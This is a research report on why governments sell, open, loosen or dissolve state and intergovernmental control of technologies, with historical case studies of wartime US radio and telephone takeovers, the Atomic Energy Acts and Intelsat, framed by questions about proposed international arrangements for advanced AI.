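# Why governments give up state or pooled control of technologies, and what that suggests for AI

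## What counts as unwinding, and the six causes proposed for it

A technology is under state control when one government owns it or decides by law who may use it. After the Second World War, for example, the United States government owned the country's uranium enrichment plants. Control is pooled when several governments exercise it together, through a joint body or an agreement. One such body was Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization that owned and ran satellites for international telephone and television traffic.

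Governments have sold many of their arrangements for state or pooled control of technologies, opened them to rivals, loosened their rules or dissolved them. This report calls all of these "unwinding." Six causes come up repeatedly in explanations of why it happens: the original threat faded, the technology spread, money was short, privatization was in fashion, outside systems competed, or commercial interests captured the governing body. Some people now propose a similar arrangement for advanced AI, whether a joint project, public ownership, a treaty limit or binding oversight. How long it would last depends in part on which of these causes ended the earlier arrangements, and whether they would apply again.

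### Owning a technology and restricting its use

A government that owns a satellite system decides who gets capacity on it and must pay to build and replace the satellites. A government that only restricts a technology leaves the factories in private hands and relies on licences, export rules or secrecy law. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies agreed which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, owned no technology.

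The difference between ownership and restriction matters when looking for causes because the costs fall on different people. The treasury pays for ownership, while the firms that lose sales bear most of the cost of restriction. A shortage of public money is therefore a natural explanation for selling a satellite system but an odd one for relaxing an export rule.

### Four forms of unwinding

In a sale, the state or joint body transfers its assets to private owners, often to a single successor company. Opening to competition leaves the public operator in place but ends its monopoly. In a loosening, the government keeps its rules but applies them to fewer goods, users or destinations. In a dissolution, the governing body or the agreement ceases to exist. One arrangement can go through several of these in turn.

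None of the four proves by itself that control has ended. *The Meaning of Privatization* (Starr, 1988) calls privatization a "fuzzy concept", and the term covers outsourcing, where a government hires a firm to do the work but still decides what the work is. Even an outright sale can leave the state in charge. *Reluctant privatization* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2006) uses its title phrase for a transfer of ownership rights without a matching transfer of control rights. In a large sample of privatized firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, it found that governments still held voting control of 62.4% at the end of 2000. Some governments had remained the largest shareholder. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) reports that others, typically in common-law countries, had kept a golden share, which gives its holder powers (often a veto) out of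 proportion to its value. The sample covers privatized firms of every kind, so the figure does not carry over directly to strategic technologies, though governments seem unlikely to be more careless about keeping control of those.

The other forms need the same caution. A ministry that takes last decade's computers off its control list while adding this decade's has moved its threshold, but may control as much as before. A dissolved committee may be replaced by one with the same members. The practical test is whether the government, or group of governments, can still refuse the technology to someone who wants it and can pay.

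### Triggers and enabling conditions

A trigger is a cause without which the unwinding would not have happened when it did. An enabling condition made the unwinding possible or easier but did not determine its timing. Political scientists who study turning points make a similar distinction. Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, separates permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which bring about the change within that looser setting. García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, note that one event can both permit and produce an outcome, and they propose a thought experiment for each. To judge whether an event permitted an outcome, the historian removes the event, holds everything else fixed and asks whether the outcome could still have occurred. To judge whether it produced the outcome, the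 historian keeps the event and changes the surrounding circumstances.

To identify a trigger, it helps to ask whether the unwinding would have come later if the cause had. Asking only whether the unwinding would have happened without the cause is not enough, because removing an enabling condition may also prevent it. Suppose private firms have been able to run a state satellite system for ten years, and a budget crisis then leads to its sale. The sale would have come in the same year if the firms had gained that ability three years later, but it would have come three years later if the crisis had. The crisis is therefore the trigger, and the firms' ability is the enabling condition.

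Some unwindings may have no trigger. García-Montoya and Mahoney contrast critical events with gradual change, in which many small, unremarkable causes work in the same direction until they produce the outcome. A control that officials relax a little every year for twenty years may be an example of gradual change, and looking for a decisive moment would then be misleading.

### How each cause is supposed to work

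One proposed cause is a **fading threat**. Maintaining control costs money, reduces trade and causes quarrels with allies, and politicians accept this while they fear an enemy. When a war ends or a rival weakens, people who always disliked the control meet less opposition. Legislators then decline to renew it, or allied governments stop enforcing it.

**Diffusion** is the spread of a technology to people and states whom the controllers cannot reach. An export ban hurts its target only while the target cannot build the technology itself or buy it elsewhere. Once outside engineers make an equivalent, the ban no longer denies the target anything, and the controlling country's own firms lose orders. Exporters complain to the trade ministry, and officials drop the rule, though they may fear the target as much as before.

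A **shortage of money** works through finance ministries. When an operator needs new plants or launches, the government can save money by no longer funding it and raise money by selling it. Econlib, an online economics library, notes that the decision to privatize usually involves money. *Why privatize?* (Rosa and Pérard, 2007) includes among the possible explanations a difference in what the state and private owners pay to raise funds. The pressure can also come from abroad. *Promoting Privatization* (2019), an opinion piece from Global Issues, describes how the World Bank tied credit to adjustment programmes that prescribed privatization. It says many developing countries sold because a lender required it, while many other governments adopted the same policies by choice.

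Governments that sell by choice may be following the **fashion for privatization**, even without a crisis. Politicians and their advisers come to believe that private owners run things better, take office, and look for things to sell. *Privatization*, a review of the research, traces such programmes to the microeconomic assumption that private ownership gives managers a reason to use resources well, and describes the results as mixed. This belief is a cause only where the decision-makers held it. *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories* (Jacobs, 2011) insists that an idea recited afterwards to justify a choice made on other grounds did not produce that choice.

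An **outside competitor** is a rival system or supplier that does not belong to the controlled arrangement. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* gives the fullest account of how it puts pressure on a pooled body. Members dissatisfied with their share of influence can credibly threaten to leave if they can get what they need elsewhere, and the body must then adjust or lose them. If they have no alternative, the body can stay rigid for decades. For instance, many kinds of donor can give development aid, but emergency lending in a financial crisis needs worldwide surveillance and large sums at short notice, which favours a single institution. Even a credible threat may work slowly. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, after failing in 1984 to win more say for the largest contributors, and serious reform came only in 1999.

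Lipscy tested this theory on Intelsat and other bodies, but it is about bargaining over influence. To explain unwinding, it needs an added step, in which members conclude that only a sale or an opening to rivals will keep the body's users from leaving.

**Capture** is the most carefully defined of the six causes. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) defines it as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Firms lobby, finance campaigns and hire former officials, or officials simply come to share the firms' vocabulary. The officials then weaken the rules or hand over the assets on terms that favor the firms. A governing body can also come to serve the company that will succeed it, as when managers of a state operator draft the terms of its sale while expecting to run the private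 firm.

Capture can also preserve a control. The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory held that industries acquire regulation because it shuts out newcomers. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the railroads' federal regulator, because he expected the regulator to come round to the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, where firms weaken regulation. To predict whether a captured body would keep or weaken a control, one therefore has to know whether the firms with influence gained or lost from that control.

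### What each cause should leave in the record

If these mechanisms differ, the evidence for each should also differ, especially in who pushed first, the order of events, and which members or agencies resisted.

| Cause, if it was the trigger | Who pushes first, and when | Who resists | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading threat | Legislators or ministers, soon after a war ends or a rival weakens | Members nearest to the remaining danger | Proposals date from the height of the danger, or the control outlives the danger by many years |
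| Diffusion | Exporters and trade ministries, once outsiders offer an equivalent product | Defence agencies that doubt the outsiders' product is as good | Officials free goods that nobody else makes, or go on restricting goods on open sale abroad |
| Shortage of money | Finance ministries or lenders, during a deficit or before a large investment falls due | The operator's staff, and users who enjoy low prices | The sale proceeds in years of surplus, or costs the treasury more than keeping the operator would |
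| Fashion for privatization | Politicians who favoured private ownership before they took office, and who sell unrelated assets in the same years | Public-sector unions, and member governments with other convictions | Governments of opposite convictions sell similar assets at the same time |
| Outside competitor | Members or customers who could use the rival, after it enters or credibly announces that it will | Members whom the rival would not serve | The rival appears only after the opening, or members with no alternative push first |
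| Capture | Firms or managers who stand to gain, before any official proposal | Competitors of the successor company, and officials beyond the firms' reach | The firms opposed the change, or benefited without having sought it |

Some of these traces are stronger evidence than others. Bennett (*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, 2014) distinguishes tests that a hypothesis must pass to survive from "smoking gun" tests, which support a hypothesis that passes but do not exclude other explanations. The order of events mostly provides the first kind of test. A rival satellite that reached orbit after the vote to sell cannot have triggered the vote, unless members knew it was coming. A letter in which a company drafts a clause that a ministry later adopts is closer to a smoking gun for capture, but the ministry may have wanted the clause anyway because the threat had gone.

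Capture is harder still to establish. Carpenter and Moss ask for a defensible account of what the public interest was, evidence that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that the industry had a motive and benefited is not enough. Olney's letter, which scholars quoted for decades as proof of capture, contains only a prediction by an interested observer. As Carpenter and Moss concede, the test probably misses some real cases because firms seldom document their efforts to influence policy.

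### Why the evidence can mislead

A study of unwinding that looks only at arrangements that ended can mistake their shared features for causes, because arrangements that survived may have the same features. Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, demonstrated this problem with a different question. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all had fast growth and a repressed labour force, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries alone, but only 7% in the wide sample, where the slope was slightly negative. She did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a simple two-variable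 test cannot do that. But she showed that slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones, which scholars could not have learned by studying only the fast-growing countries.

Budget deficits are the likely equivalent here. Nearly every government runs one at some point, so deficits will appear in the history of almost any sale, and also in the history of many state operators that were never sold. Only arrangements that lasted can correct for this. As Geddes notes, cases that ended can still explain differences among themselves, such as why one government sold and another only loosened its rules. They can also show that a cause was not necessary, if some arrangement ended without it. Choosing which surviving arrangements to use for comparison is hard, because it is seldom clear which ones faced a real prospect of ending. Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls*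 notes that debates over selection bias often stall over this choice.

Timing also makes the causes hard to separate. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the Cold War ended, governments across the world were selling state firms, and new suppliers were entering markets that had been monopolies, so an arrangement that unwound in those years will seem to fit several causes. Jacobs argues that such overlap is often no accident, because voters choose politicians whose beliefs suit the voters' interests, and changed circumstances affect both which beliefs are credible and which actions are in people's interests. His example is Soviet foreign policy under Gorbachev, where "new thinking" about security and a weak economy both favored accommodation with the West. Economic weakness probably helped bring Gorbachev to power if he believed in the new thinking, and gave him every reason to profess it if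 he did not.

Comparing whole countries or decades will rarely separate causes that occur together like this. Jacobs recommends following a single case over a long period, looking at sequences of events, flows of information and the membership of organizations, as well as what leaders said when they decided. Causes are easier to separate in pooled arrangements, because the members went through the same decade with different budgets, convictions and alternatives. If only the members that could turn to a rival system wanted change, the conditions of the decade alone cannot explain it.

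The reasons leaders give may not be their only ones. *Privatization and political theory* observes that the stated aim of Margaret Thatcher's privatizations in Britain was economic efficiency, but her party was well aware that they might also weaken organized labour. Historians usually look for leaders' real reasons in private papers, but O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why did they do that?*, argues that private settings do not systematically reveal them. A minister writing to a colleague also has someone to persuade. O'Mahoney adds that people often have several reasons for one act, and sometimes would not have acted without all of them. He proposes choosing between rival accounts by consilience, which favours the account that explains several different kinds of evidence together. Under that rule, a minister's speech about efficiency counts for more if the same minister had argued for private ownership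 in opposition, accepted a lower price in order to create competition, and sold other firms that were making money.

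## Controls made for war: American radio, telephones and atomic energy

Wars have end dates, so they offer a fairly good test of the fading-threat explanation, under which control should end soon after the enemy's defeat. The United States took over the country's radio stations in April 1917, its railways in December 1917 and its telephone and telegraph lines in July 1918, and by March 1920 private companies were running all three again. During the Second World War the government built an atomic industry, and it kept its monopoly after the war. Congress first opened that monopoly to private firms in 1954, a year after the Soviet Union's first thermonuclear test.

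### The takeovers of 1917 and 1918

The government could take over radio easily because the Radio Act of 1912 already let the President close or use any station in wartime. Woodrow Wilson invoked it on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the war. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how the Navy absorbed more than fifty commercial stations into its own network, closed the others, and made amateurs certify that they had lowered their antennas and sealed their equipment.

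Congress was warier of government control of the telephone and telegraph lines. A proposal for permanent government operation of the telephones, introduced in January 1918, died in committee. That June, telegraph operators were threatening to strike against Western Union, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson told Congress that government control was necessary to stop spies using the lines and to prevent a paralysis of the system. To get a bill through, its supporters limited it to the duration of the war and produced a letter of support from Wilson. The House passed it 222 to 4. The sponsor, Representative James Aswell, denied that permanent ownership would follow, though Burleson thought a well-run system would probably never return to private control.

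Wilson had given assurances that he would use the power only if the telegraphers went on strike. He signed the resolution on 16 July 1918 and put the lines under Burleson from midnight on 31 July, although there had been no strike.

The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so Burleson left the companies' managers in place. He guaranteed AT&T, the largest telephone company, its usual dividend of eight dollars a share, while the government took on the risk of losses. From January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives ran the system. Burleson thought competition between telephone companies was wasteful and approved 34 mergers of competing operations.

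Customers had expected government ownership to lower prices, as it had in Britain after the state took over the telephones in 1911. Instead Burleson introduced an installation charge within a month, raised long-distance rates by 20% from January 1919 and approved higher local rates in March. The increases came to roughly $50 million, but the system ran at a loss and cost the Treasury just over $13 million. In April a strike by telephone workers spread across parts of New England. Burleson had calculated that meeting the Boston union's demands nationwide would cost the companies about another $50 million.

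### The Navy's bid for radio, and RCA

The Navy wanted to own American radio before the United States entered the First World War. Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, part of an official Navy history, describes a December 1916 letter in which Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to provide for buying every commercial station within two years. Daniels wanted to end interference, duplicated effort and poor discipline among operators, and he argued that the government had to control the stations before the first hint of hostilities. Daniels (1917), in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*, added that private stations had been "a serious menace to our neutrality". In a letter to President Wilson, he asked him to remove the danger "for all time".

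Ten days after the armistice of 11 November 1918, Representative Joshua Alexander, chairman of the committee that would hear the bill, introduced legislation for permanent Navy control of radio, with Wilson's support. Navy officials now argued that the government needed a practical monopoly to carry out international agreements and keep commercial traffic from interfering with messages to the fleet, according to a newspaper report, *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*. They could also point to the Navy's wartime radio work. On 12 December, the day the hearings opened, the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918) ranked that work second only to moving troops.

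The hearings lasted a week and went badly for the Navy. *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill* reports that on the last day private companies, equipment manufacturers and the Radio Club of America all testified against the bill, and that the only witness in favour was a student of electrophysics. Committee members were also angry that the Navy had used wartime funds to buy radio stations after the committee declined to approve the purchases. On 16 January 1919 they tabled the bill unanimously, and it never came back.

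The monopoly bill failed before the Republicans, who favoured private industry, took control of Congress. Howeth gives some of the credit for its failure to the elections of November 1918, in which they won both houses. But *The Extraordinary Session of Congress*, a newspaper report on the opening of the new Congress, dates Republican control to that session, which began in May 1919. The committee that shelved the bill belonged to the outgoing Democratic Congress, and its chairman had sponsored the bill. The election may still have discouraged some members, and it probably doomed Daniels's second attempt in July 1919.

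Most naval officers then gave up on public ownership and tried to get radio into private American hands. American Marconi, the only important American radio operating company before the war, was a subsidiary of British Marconi, and officers feared that Britain would dominate radio as it already dominated undersea cables. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) identifies the immediate danger as British Marconi's offer to buy 24 Alexanderson alternators from General Electric for about $3 million. These large generators made reliable transoceanic radio possible, and British Marconi wanted exclusive use of them. In April 1919 two naval officers, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, appealed to General Electric's directors, who broke off the negotiations.

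General Electric now had no buyer for its expensive machine. Owen Young, who led the company's side of the talks, agreed to set up an American radio company if the government would grant it a monopoly by charter, and naval officers helped draft the charter. Daniels would not sign it without consulting the Cabinet and Congress. General Electric went ahead without it, bought the British holding in American Marconi in September, and incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919. RCA's articles allowed only American citizens to serve as directors or officers and let foreigners vote no more than 20% of the stock. They also let the government take part in the company's affairs as far as the directors thought advisable. Bullard attended 29 of 32 meetings as Wilson's representative.

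General Electric gained a great deal from this arrangement, but the history is poor evidence for capture. Firms that capture a governing body push first, whereas here the Navy approached a company that was about to make a sale to the British. Howeth, a retired naval captain, had reason to think well of the officers involved, but Janson and Yoo also say the Navy made the approach. RCA gave the Navy most of what it had wanted from ownership.

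The government formally gave up its wartime control of radio on 1 March 1920. It kept the stations it had bought, and Congress allowed them to carry commercial messages wherever private service was lacking. The President also kept the power to take over radio in an emergency. That power became part of the Communications Act of 1934, and a House committee report, *Powers of President*, later cited it as the model for a similar power over wire communications.

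### The return of the wires

Burleson tried to keep the telephones and telegraphs permanently. On 29 November he drafted a statement for Wilson to send to Congress, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* (Burleson, 1918). In it he observed that every other principal nation ran its own system. He argued that the service had to reach everyone, as the post did, because a telephone is more useful the more people have one. Hundreds of thousands of citizens were paying for two telephones because rival companies did not connect with each other. He valued the companies' physical property at almost $1.8 billion and recognized that the main public objection was the cost of buying it straight after an expensive war. He proposed leasing the lines for the time being. Because the government could borrow more cheaply than the companies, he claimed, the savings on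 interest and dividends would pay for the whole purchase in about 25 years.

A House committee took up the question in January 1919, after its chairman introduced a resolution directing Burleson to negotiate for the lines. According to its report of 29 January, many members wanted a longer extension of control, but a majority favoured returning the lines on 31 December 1919. By late April Burleson himself had recommended their return. The Commonwealth's *Government Returning Telegraph and Telephone Lines to Owners, April 29, 1919* (1919) carried the Associated Press's news that Wilson had approved. In a message cabled from the peace conference on 20 May, Wilson (1919) told the new Congress that the lines would "of course" go back, and asked it to consider how to make them a uniform national system under private owners.

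When committees of both houses held hearings between 29 May and 5 June, hardly anyone spoke for keeping government control. AT&T and the independent companies wanted their property back. State regulators had lost their power over local rates, and on 2 June the Supreme Court confirmed the loss by upholding Burleson's increases as an exercise of the war power. The union witness thought his members could get better terms from the companies than from Burleson. Aswell, who had sponsored the takeover, had already said that he owed his constituents an apology if government control meant higher rates. Both houses agreed on a bill on 27 June, Wilson signed it on 11 July, and the companies took the lines back at midnight on 31 July 1919.

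### Peace, prices or the new Congress

Janson and Yoo give several reasons for the telephone network's return to private control: the promise that government control would be temporary, the rate rises, the alienated unions and regulators, and a general sense that the government had run the network badly. They suggest that the government's inability to control costs was perhaps the most important reason cited in the 1919 hearings, but the President had already made his decision before those hearings took place.

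The end of the war is the more likely trigger for the return of the lines. Congress had granted the power by an enormous majority, but only for the war, and a few months earlier it had refused a permanent scheme that level of support. If the fighting had lasted another year, Burleson would very probably have kept the lines for another year, however much customers disliked their bills. The January committee had already settled on a return within the year before local rates rose and the New England strike began. These later grievances and the new Congress brought the date forward from December to July and ensured that nobody could build a majority for an extension.

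The radio and railway takeovers support the same conclusion. Nothing in the histories of the radio bill suggests that rate rises or strikes contributed to its defeat, so neither was necessary for ending government control. On the railways, the unions liked federal control, which had brought them higher wages, and the companies were in no hurry to end it because the government had allowed them higher rates than their usual regulator. The law let control continue for 21 months after the war, but Wilson announced that he would end it on 1 March 1920, and Congress passed a law to settle the terms. Railways, wires and radio had different supporters and different finances, but all returned to private operation within sixteen months of the armistice.

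The controls did not end automatically when the fighting stopped, though. By law, control of the wires would have lasted until the President proclaimed the ratification of a peace treaty. The Senate never approved the Treaty of Versailles, and Congress did not declare the war with Germany over until July 1921. If Congress had been content with government telephones, it could have kept them for two more years by doing nothing.

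The government could also easily return the telephones to private control, because the companies had kept their shareholders, their names and in most cases their managers. It had to do little more than set a date. John and Laborie argue that the wartime Signal Corps project also helped to discredit government ownership of the telephone.

### The atomic monopoly

After the Second World War, the atomic industry had no previous owners to whom the government could return it. The army's Manhattan Project had built the uranium and plutonium plants from nothing, in secret, with public money. In 1945 and 1946 Congress argued at length about whether soldiers or civilians should control the plants, but hardly discussed private ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over in January 1947. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with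 nine members from each house of Congress, oversaw the commission.

The 1946 Act went further than anything Daniels had proposed for radio. The commission owned all fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and every plant that could make it in quantity. The law also made information about weapons and about the production or use of fissionable material secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and called this information Restricted Data. Even Britain, which had taken part in the wartime project, lost access. The commission hired private firms to run its plants, and it inherited about 4,000 civilian government employees and nearly 38,000 contractor employees. This was outsourcing rather than privatization, since the firms owned neither the plants nor the product.

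Congress loosened federal control of atomic energy in two main steps, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act | 1964 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Government only | Government only | No change |
| Power reactors | No private ownership in practice | Private firms may own and run them under licence | No change |
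| Fissionable material | Government owns all of it | Government still owns it, and supplies it to licensees for a charge | Private firms may own it under licence, and must own their power-reactor fuel after June 1973 |
| Secret data | No general route for private firms | Firms with permits may use data relevant to civilian work | No change |
| Patents | None on weapons or on making fissionable material | Available for civilian inventions, some with compulsory licensing | No change |
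| Civilian cooperation abroad | No exchange of industrial information until Congress finds that international safeguards work | Allowed under agreements with individual countries | No change |

### Why Congress let private firms in

The Soviet threat grew in these years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and its first thermonuclear device in August 1953. Later estimates put its stockpile at about 150 warheads in 1954 and about 5,000 in 1964. In 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Congress allowed the government to share weapon design information with Britain again. In that case the growing threat was itself a reason to loosen controls, because it made a capable ally more valuable.

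The spread of nuclear knowledge explains part of the change. Lawmakers wrote the 1946 Act to keep the bomb secret, above all from the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949. President Dwight Eisenhower said in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953 that knowledge of nuclear weapons would eventually spread to other nations, possibly to all of them. Secrecy about reactors had become less useful, but it still kept American firms from working on them.

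Foreign progress on civilian power only partly explains the new Act, because it gave Congress a reason to hurry but not a reason to prefer private owners. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor at Obninsk to the grid in June 1954, too late to start the process. Eisenhower signed the Act on 30 August 1954, but he had sent his proposals to Congress in February, and the Joint Committee had held hearings on private atomic power in the summer of 1953. Britain's much larger station at Calder Hall did not open until October 1956. Members of Congress did know that rivals were working on power reactors, and by 1953 Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, was warning that a nuclear power race might draw energy-poor countries towards Moscow. But Murray concluded that the government should build reactors itself. Obninsk and Calder Hall were both state projects, as was most of the first full-scale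 American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. In 1956 Democrats in Congress used the foreign lead to argue for a programme of government-built reactors, and their bill passed the Senate before the House narrowly defeated it.

Atoms for Peace explains the 1954 Act's provisions on foreign cooperation. Eisenhower had proposed an international agency to which the nuclear powers would contribute fissionable material for peaceful use, and the United States could not offer other countries reactors or fuel under the 1946 restrictions. The policy does little to explain why the Act let American electricity companies own reactors at home.

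The interests of firms and the beliefs of the party in power help explain why the government loosened its control of atomic energy. In 1951 the commission gave several industrial teams, including Dow Chemical with Detroit Edison, access to its reactor data. The teams reported that nuclear electricity was technically possible but would not be profitable unless the government also bought the plutonium, and they asked for a change in the law. The Republicans who took office in January 1953 already believed in private enterprise. They also sold the synthetic rubber plants that the government had built during the war and resisted new public power projects, as one would expect if they were acting on conviction. The Senate debate on the atomic bill was largely a long fight over public versus private electricity, and soldiers' worries about secrecy played a small part in it.

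The firms' later conduct suggests that they wanted the option to build nuclear plants more than the plants themselves. Few companies rushed to build after 1954, and many waited until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million and had the government cover most of that sum. No electricity company ordered a large plant on commercial terms, without direct government support, until December 1963.

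Most plausibly, the spread of nuclear technology made the 1954 opening possible, and the change of government determined its timing and its private form. This conclusion is less certain than the one about the telephones, because no single event played the part that the armistice played in 1918. The commission had also brought in the industrial teams while Harry Truman was still President, so a Democratic administration might have opened the field a few years later, perhaps with more public plants.

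By the time of the 1964 law, the government had more nuclear material than it needed. It had built its enrichment plants and plutonium reactors for the weapons programme, and by January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was cutting enriched uranium output by a quarter and closing four plutonium reactors. The surplus gave the government less reason to own all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, and leasing fuel to a growing industry would have tied up public money. Relations with Moscow had also eased somewhat after the test-ban treaty of 1963. Nuclear fears remained, though. The Cuban missile crisis was less than two years old when Johnson signed the law on 26 August 1964, and China tested its first bomb seven weeks later.

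### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act instructed the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. Critics have long treated the commission as a captured agency, and one early licensing decision supports their view. In June 1956 the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety reported that the available information did not give enough assurance that a proposed fast breeder reactor near Detroit, backed by Detroit Edison and other companies, could operate without endangering the public. The commission kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit in August. Trade unions challenged the permit, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, but no one outside the plant was injured. The commission also withheld an updated estimate of the damage a severe accident could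 do. Its experts had worked on the estimate in 1964 and 1965, but the commission did not release it until 1973.

Carpenter and Moss count a policy as captured only if the industry's deliberate action moved it away from the public interest. The companies behind the Detroit reactor wanted the permit, but the commission also wanted the reactor, which was part of a demonstration programme it had designed, and the Joint Committee was pressing it to show results. An agency that Congress orders to promote an industry may favour that industry without any lobbying. The evidence of bias is strong, but the evidence that firms caused it is thinner. "Conflict of duties" therefore describes much of the record better than "capture" does.

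The commission's double role also cannot have triggered the 1954 opening, because the same Act opened the industry and created the role. It could at most have helped to bring about later steps, such as the 1964 law, which the commission supported. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and put weapons and research under another agency. This ended the conflict between the two roles but did not return reactors or fuel to the state.

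### What the state kept

Nobody in the United States may privately own, make or trade a nuclear weapon, and neither the 1954 Act nor the 1964 Act changed that rule. Contractors still run the weapons laboratories and factories, as they did in 1947, but the government owns the bombs and the material in them. It also kept control of uranium enrichment, so for years after 1964 a private company that owned its uranium still had to pay the government to enrich it. In 1998 the government sold the business that ran the enrichment plants but kept the plants themselves.

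The parts that Congress did open stayed under licence. A company needs permission to build a reactor, possess the fuel or export either, and the United States later pooled some of its export rules with other countries through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The government can therefore still refuse civilian nuclear technology to a customer who can pay for it, whereas after July 1919 it had no comparable say over who could have a telephone.

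The legal category of Restricted Data also remains in the Atomic Energy Act, though it has lost some force. In March 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author had drawn largely on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information.

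## Intelsat: from treaty organization to private company

The American government could decide alone what to do with its telephones and reactors, but Intelsat had more than 140 member governments when it became a private company in 2001. Their disagreements help show which causes mattered. Some writers also cite Intelsat as a model for an international AI project.

### How Intelsat worked

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with three government appointees among its fifteen directors, and told it to find foreign partners for a worldwide satellite system. According to *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson, 1985), American officials hoped a single system would lower costs through large scale, avoid duplicate ground stations, serve every country, and show a commitment to the peaceful use of space. Eleven members signed an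 interim agreement in 1964, and COMSAT managed Intelsat until 1979.

Under the interim agreement, COMSAT cast about 60% of the votes, and other governments wanted a larger say. Eighty-five countries concluded the permanent agreements in 1971. These took effect in 1973 and capped any one member's vote on the governing board at 40%.

Under the resulting structure, described in Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005), each government named one telecommunications operator, called its signatory, to pay the country's share of the satellites and sell their capacity at home. Most governments named the state post and telephone office, while the United States named COMSAT. Every government had one vote in the Assembly of Parties, which met every two years to set general policy. Each signatory invested in and owned a share of the system roughly equal to its country's share of the use, and its vote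 on the Board of Governors, which ran the business, depended on its investment share. COMSAT's share was 23% by 1985.

Intelsat charged every country the same price for the same kind of service, so users on the busy Atlantic routes helped pay for the less busy ones. To protect this arrangement, Article XIV(d) of the treaty barred members from setting up separate satellites for international public traffic if these would do Intelsat "significant economic harm." Katkin doubts that Intelsat could have enforced the rule against a determined member.

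Intelsat had already relaxed the rule for members with alternatives. Western Europe's telephone ministries wanted their own regional system, Eutelsat, and declared that without it they would not use satellites at all. Intelsat concluded that a European system would therefore do it no harm, and approved it in 1979. Indonesia got less, even though it had its own satellites. Intelsat persuaded it not to use them for a regional news service. Lipscy's theory predicts this pattern.

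### The American decision of 1984

On 11 March 1983 a small firm called Orion asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American communications companies, for permission to launch a satellite over the Atlantic. Orion planned to sell capacity to large corporations for their internal calls and data. Its founders were a former FCC lawyer and a former congressional aide. Cowhey and Aronson noted two years later that it had no satellites and no known customers. Fimea and Mann (1986), in *INTELSAT*, list five more applicants from August 1983 to May 1985, including the Pan American Satellite Corporation, or PanAmSat.

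Intelsat and COMSAT fought back. In October 1983 Intelsat's management won a unanimous vote against Orion in the Assembly of Parties, and in 1984 Intelsat spent $2 million on lobbying. Its consultants predicted that losing the monopoly would increase the cost of using its satellites by 15 to 36%. Intelsat also argued that most of the applicants would never raise the $250 million needed for a satellite system.

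President Ronald Reagan nevertheless determined on 28 November 1984 that separate international satellite systems were "required in the national interest." His administration barred the new systems from connecting to the public telephone network and required at least one foreign authority to approve each system and join the United States in consulting Intelsat about it. The ban on telephone connections was a large concession to Intelsat, because public networks carried roughly 90% of telecommunications traffic at the time. In January 1985 every member except the United States backed a resolution urging members not to take part in separate systems between America and Europe. Intelsat did not then use Article XIV(d) against the separate systems, and the FCC approved several applications that year. PanAmSat's first satellite, launched in 1988, was the first private American satellite to offer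 international service.

This order of events is a problem for the competition account. Washington changed its policy four years before PanAmSat had a satellite in orbit, and all the other members opposed the change. The applications came before the decision, but they were hardly a credible threat by themselves, since the applicants needed American permission and most had little money. According to Cowhey and Aronson, no other system could seriously threaten Intelsat without carrying traffic to the United States, and no government had seriously considered challenging the monopoly until Washington changed its policy. The rivals therefore existed largely because of the American decision.

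Cowhey and Aronson trace that decision to deregulation in the United States. The FCC had opened the domestic satellite market in 1970 and let American satellites serve Canada and Bermuda in 1981. The government was also breaking up AT&T's telephone monopoly. Once officials had concluded that competition worked at home, they found it hard to defend a monopoly abroad, and customers who had gained from domestic competition wanted the same abroad. Orion's founders understood this and timed their application accordingly. But four other firms applied within fifteen months of Orion, which suggests that someone else would have forced a decision at about the same time if Orion had not.

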